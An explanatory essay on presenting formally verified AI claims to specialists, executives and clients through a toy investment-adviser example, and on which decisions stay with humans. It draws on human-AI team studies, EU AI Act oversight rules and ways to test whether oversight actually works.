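| Proved | "Every client who enters a loss tolerance of 3 or less and a horizon of 40 years or less gets a portfolio with at most 20% shares." |
| Taken for granted, most doubtful first | "1. Clients understand the question about losses. Nobody has tested this. 2. The web form rejects horizons above 40 years. Nobody has checked this since the last redesign. 3. The program in use is the version in the proof. The software checks this at every release." |
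| Not covered | "Losses, fees, and clients whose answers fall outside the limits above." |
| Near miss | "A client with a tolerance of 3 and a horizon of 46 years would get 20.2% shares." |
| Judged by people | "Reviewers found 1,998 of 2,000 sample portfolios suitable." |

The last line is less impressive than "99.9%". With two failures in 2,000, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6 in 2,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming that the sample resembles real clients and that the reviewers were right. A specialist might want these details on the screen, while others mainly need to see that people made this judgement and no checker proved it.

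The evidence for these changes varies a good deal:

| Change | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| State the proved claim in plain words | Indirect. Students in *LeanSide* usually recognised mistranslations when asked, but near-English didn't improve people's judgements of rules at MIT. |
| Show a near miss | Indirect. Bosch engineers understood failed checks better in Kaleeswaran and colleagues' study, which had no comparison group. |
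| Rank the assumptions by doubt | Untested |
| List what the proof doesn't cover | Mixed results for other technologies. Carreira's test of formal verification is still a plan. |
| Separate proved facts from judgements | Untested |
| Replace 99.9% with a count | Good evidence from other fields that counts help with some calculations, but none for this kind of screen |
| Move the figure away from the top | Indirect. Anchoring is well established, but nobody has tested where to put a figure in a safety report. |

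Ranking the assumptions calls for some caution, though it seems sensible, because the order is a judgement and readers may stop after the first item. Placing the reason for its rank beside each assumption at least lets an expert disagree. Showing a near miss could also mislead people into thinking it is the only gap, or scare them away from a good product, so its label should say it is one example.

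No experiment supports presenting proof separately from judgement, but it is probably worth doing anyway. It takes one extra line, and without it readers can't tell whether a figure describes the proof or the judgement. The case for a long list of exclusions is weaker, since each added line makes the others easier to skip.

### The same proof for three readers

Dykstra argues that different people need different explanations. Auditors need the claims, the evidence for them, their limits, and the name of whoever accepted the remaining uncertainty. Executives need to know which unknowns they are accepting and which risks they can't pass on to a supplier. Users need to know what the system decided about them and how they can challenge it. The toy adviser's screen can have a version for each group, but nobody has tested these versions.

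A version for specialists would put the formula next to its plain-English translation and let the reader open each definition. It would list the axioms, name the checker and offer a way to rerun the proof. It would also let the reader drop an assumption or change a limit and see what happens, as Hickey does. Specialists could describe a worrying client before seeing the verdict, because they know enough to make the exercise worthwhile and review few enough new specifications to have time for it.

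The executive's version would begin with the decision:

"If you approve this release, you accept that nobody has tested whether clients understand the question about losses. The research team will test this by 1 March. The web team must confirm before release that the form rejects horizons above 40 years. The limit on shares has a proof, but that doesn't protect clients from losses."

This leaves out the formula and the 2,000 portfolios, which the executive could open if needed. It gives the two open questions more space than the proof because an executive can act on them. It also explicitly states the downside of approving, so some executives may like it less than a percentage, just as participants disliked the forcing designs that helped them most.

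The client needs only a few sentences, shown when she chooses her answers:

"If you enter 3 or less for your tolerance of losses, we will put at most 20% of your money into shares. You can still lose money. This limit doesn't apply if you invest for more than 40 years. You can ask a person to review your portfolio."

This version leaves out the word "verified" because the client can't check the proof, and the word might suggest protection that the proof doesn't give. The third sentence matters only to the few clients who enter a long horizon, so the website could show it only to them. Better still, the developer could make the form reject long horizons, which would make the sentence unnecessary.

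A developer could test these versions by showing people each screen and asking about particular clients, such as whether the limit applies to someone with a tolerance of 3 and a horizon of 60 years, or whether a client with 19% in shares can lose money. The test would need more people than the Bosch or LeanSide studies had. If 57% of people answered a question about limits correctly with the old screen, about 160 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 72%.

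## Which decisions should stay with a human when a machine checks the proof?

Even when a screen states a proof's limits clearly, someone still has to decide what the system may do. Suppose the toy adviser's proof is valid and its specification has passed review. The bank could let the program invest for every client the proof covers, or it could require an employee to approve each portfolio first. Experiments can measure whether the employee's approval makes decisions more accurate, but they can't determine who should have the authority.

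### Three views of the human's job

In the thesis for Safeguarded AI, Ammann envisions AI working in areas that now need "human-in-the-loop oversight at every step". Proofs would replace step-by-step approval, and people would state what they want and judge whether the specification and its assumptions match it. On its programme page, ARIA expects this approach to be faster than human teams and to give stronger guarantees than they can provide alone. Ammann concedes that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

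Others want a person to approve or refuse each consequential act. Canada's rules for automated decisions in government, for instance, require a human to make the final decision where the effects on people could be serious. A person can answer for the result, and can refuse for a reason that nobody thought to put in the specification. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, suggest that EU lawmakers may have reasoned similarly, accepting occasional human errors so that people would keep making the decisions.

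Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. As a result, Green argues, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and help vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to approve that justification through a democratic review before the agency could go ahead.

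These views conflict less than they seem to. Safeguarded AI keeps people in charge of the specification, and Green's proposal allows a human veto that is supported by evidence. The hard case is when a person signs off on individual decisions and nobody has shown that this improves the decisions.

### What happens when people get the last word

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as an employee approving portfolios would.

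The researchers found that people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from a single study, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both, illustrate the difference:

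| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

Machines are much further ahead of people at checking the steps of a formal proof than they are with hotel reviews. A reviewer with a veto over the checker that gives one wrong verdict in 10,000 might catch half of its errors but also object to 2% of its correct verdicts. She would then block about 400 sound proofs for each bad one she stopped. Her veto could still be worthwhile if accepting a bad proof did more than 400 times the harm of refusing a sound one, but a second checker should do the same job with far fewer refusals.

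Generative AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). However, only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This supports giving the proof to a checker and the specification to a person. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. In the earlier review, only three experiments had divided the work in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) could easily be due to chance.

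The evidence on explanations has shifted slightly in their favor. In the 2024 review, neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference, but in the 2026 review, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. A re-analysis of the 2024 data, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), suggests that people do better when they both receive explanations and learn how their decisions turned out. Overseers of safety proofs seldom get that feedback on outcomes.

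*AutoAnalysis* itself relied on spot checks. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Even if all 30 had been right, the true error rate could have been nearly 10%. An organisation that replaces approval of every step with spot checks accepts the same kind of uncertainty.

Comparing a combination with "the better of the two" is also a demanding test, because an organisation has to choose between person and machine before it knows which will do better. The experiments cover only tasks whose results researchers could score, which rules out decisions about how much risk to accept.

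### Questions a checker can't answer

A proof could show that a hiring program always meets a fairness threshold, but people would still have to decide whether meeting it is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a program that selects candidates for job interviews. Its developer counts it as fair if each minority group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the program picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold, but one more woman would have made the rates equal. The employer might still judge the selection fair. Conversely, a court might find discrimination when the program had met the threshold, because EU discrimination law has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics.

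The question of whose interests count is just as hard to hand over. Suppose the bank runs one shared fund for 100 cautious clients and has to set a single limit on shares:

| Clients | Savings each | Limit they want |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | €10,000 | 10% |
| 30 | €20,000 | 20% |
| 10 | €200,000 | 40% |

The median choice of limit is 10% if every client counts equally and 40% if every euro does. A solver can prove that the fund obeys either limit, but it can't determine whether the bank should count clients or euros.

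Ammann's thesis calls for research on ways to let the people affected deliberate over acceptable risks, and on mathematical bargaining methods that combine their preferences. In *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, Salehi Fathabadi proposes "participatory verification", which would build stakeholders' values into the formal model. This is meant to avoid "certification theater", in which a system is technically correct but the public doesn't understand it. The paper illustrates the proposal with a case about coordinating self-driving vehicles. Someone would still have to choose whose values go into the model.

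Consultation can supply part of the answer. One Safeguarded AI team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. Such interviews can establish how deliveries fail, but they are a weaker guide to how many shortages are acceptable, because the patients who would go without medicine may disagree with the people interviewed.

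For the toy adviser, the work could be divided like this:

| Question | Who should settle it |
|---|---|
| Does every step of the proof follow? | A proof checker, with a second one as backup |
| Does the formula say what the investment expert meant? | The expert, using near misses that a tool finds |
| Is 20% the right limit for cautious clients? | People who answer to the clients, with market data to inform them |
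| Whose wishes count when clients disagree? | Clients and regulators, through a procedure they accept |
| What should happen to a client the proof doesn't cover? | An employee with the time and authority to refuse |

Having a person approve individual decisions makes most sense in the last row. A client who enters 46 years falls outside the proof, so the employee isn't rechecking the work of a checker that is nearly always right. Approval also seems sensible for rare, irreversible acts, even when a proof covers them, because the specification may be wrong. If the bank required approval for all 50 decisions a day, the employee would soon be back to watching for errors that almost never happen.

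### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and education. It requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

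- understand what the system can and can't do, and interpret its output correctly
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

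The Act comes closest to requiring human approval of each action when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The pairs in Skitka's study made as many errors as people working alone, so a second person may do little to reduce errors.

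A proof doesn't exempt a system from Article 14. But under the article, oversight measures should be "commensurate with the risks", so a provider could argue that a proved system needs less oversight. That argument would be reasonable only for the risks that the specification covers.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. It cites delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for assessing compliance. Systems put on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a separate duty on training.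 Organisations must still take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it sufficiently.

One of the missing standards concerns human oversight. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published a draft of it in August 2026 as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the public could comment until 7 October.

### Can an inspector tell whether oversight works?

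Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of testing compliance. In one, an inspector uses a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has learned about over-trust. This takes little effort, but an overseer could pass every item and still approve everything. The students Skitka tested often followed wrong instructions even when they knew they had to check them.

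The alternative is to plant errors in overseers' everyday work and count how many they catch. This takes money and expertise, and the inspector has to decide how often to repeat the test as software and staff change. The test doesn't need many errors. If an overseer catches all of 14, the inspector can be 95% confident that the overseer catches at least 80% of errors of that kind. But 14 errors in one afternoon would be easier to catch than the rare ones in ordinary work, so a fair test would spread them over months.

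Some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against, as the hiring example showed. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always find reasons for its choice afterwards. That would be very close to the false comfort Green describes.

Laux and Ruschemeier expect similar trouble in court. Awareness of automation bias is a state of mind, and a single bad decision can't show that the overseer was biased. They think courts will have to rely on expert witnesses, who could check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. An employee approving 50 portfolios in five minutes, for example, would be fairly strong evidence of it.

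Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the Act explicitly makes the provider responsible for addressing automation bias, although the deployer controls the overseers' workload and much of their training. A provider could respond by just adding a warning to the manual. It could also go too far and design a system that encourages people to overrule good advice, and the harm would then fall on the deployer and the people affected. They argue that the law should require measures that actually reduce automation bias, and that the technical standards should refer to current research on it.

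### Who else can check, and what they need to see

A regulator who receives a developer's certificate can rerun the proof checker without trusting the developer. To use the result, she also needs the specification in a form she can read, the list of assumptions, and evidence that the proof is about the program in use. The developer can supply that evidence with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the program's file that changes if anyone alters the file.

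Some developers will want to keep the program secret. Ammann's thesis mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In principle, a regulator could learn that the program with a given fingerprint keeps cautious clients below 20% shares without seeing the program. The thesis says that adapting such methods to this purpose needs more work. The developer would still have to show the regulator the specification, because judging it is the regulator's main job.

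Independent assessors need evidence that a certificate doesn't contain, such as failed tests, changes to the specification and the times when overseers approved decisions. They should choose which records to examine, since a developer could otherwise show them only the favorable ones. To run the planted-error test, they also need access to the overseers.

A second team is most useful if it starts from a plain-language description of the system's purpose and writes its own specification before seeing the first team's. Any difference between the two specifications may point to an omission.

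An AI that acts as the second reviewer may not be independent of the human one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that human and machine judgements may be correlated because both draw on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. Suppose a person and an AI each miss 30% of errors. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 9%. But if 20% of errors are of a kind that neither can recognise, and each misses one in eight of the rest independently, the share that both miss is

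0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125² ≈ 0.21

The second reviewer then reduces the share of missed errors from 30% to 21%, which is less than half the improvement we would see if the two reviewers missed errors independently.

A team that attacks the running system is less likely to share the first team's blind spots, because it doesn't have to accept the specification. Ammann's thesis cites HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In that programme, formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system core, held up under sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. The attacking team needs access to the system as people use it, and permission to try things that the proof's assumptions rule out. With the toy adviser, the team might start by typing 60 into the web form.
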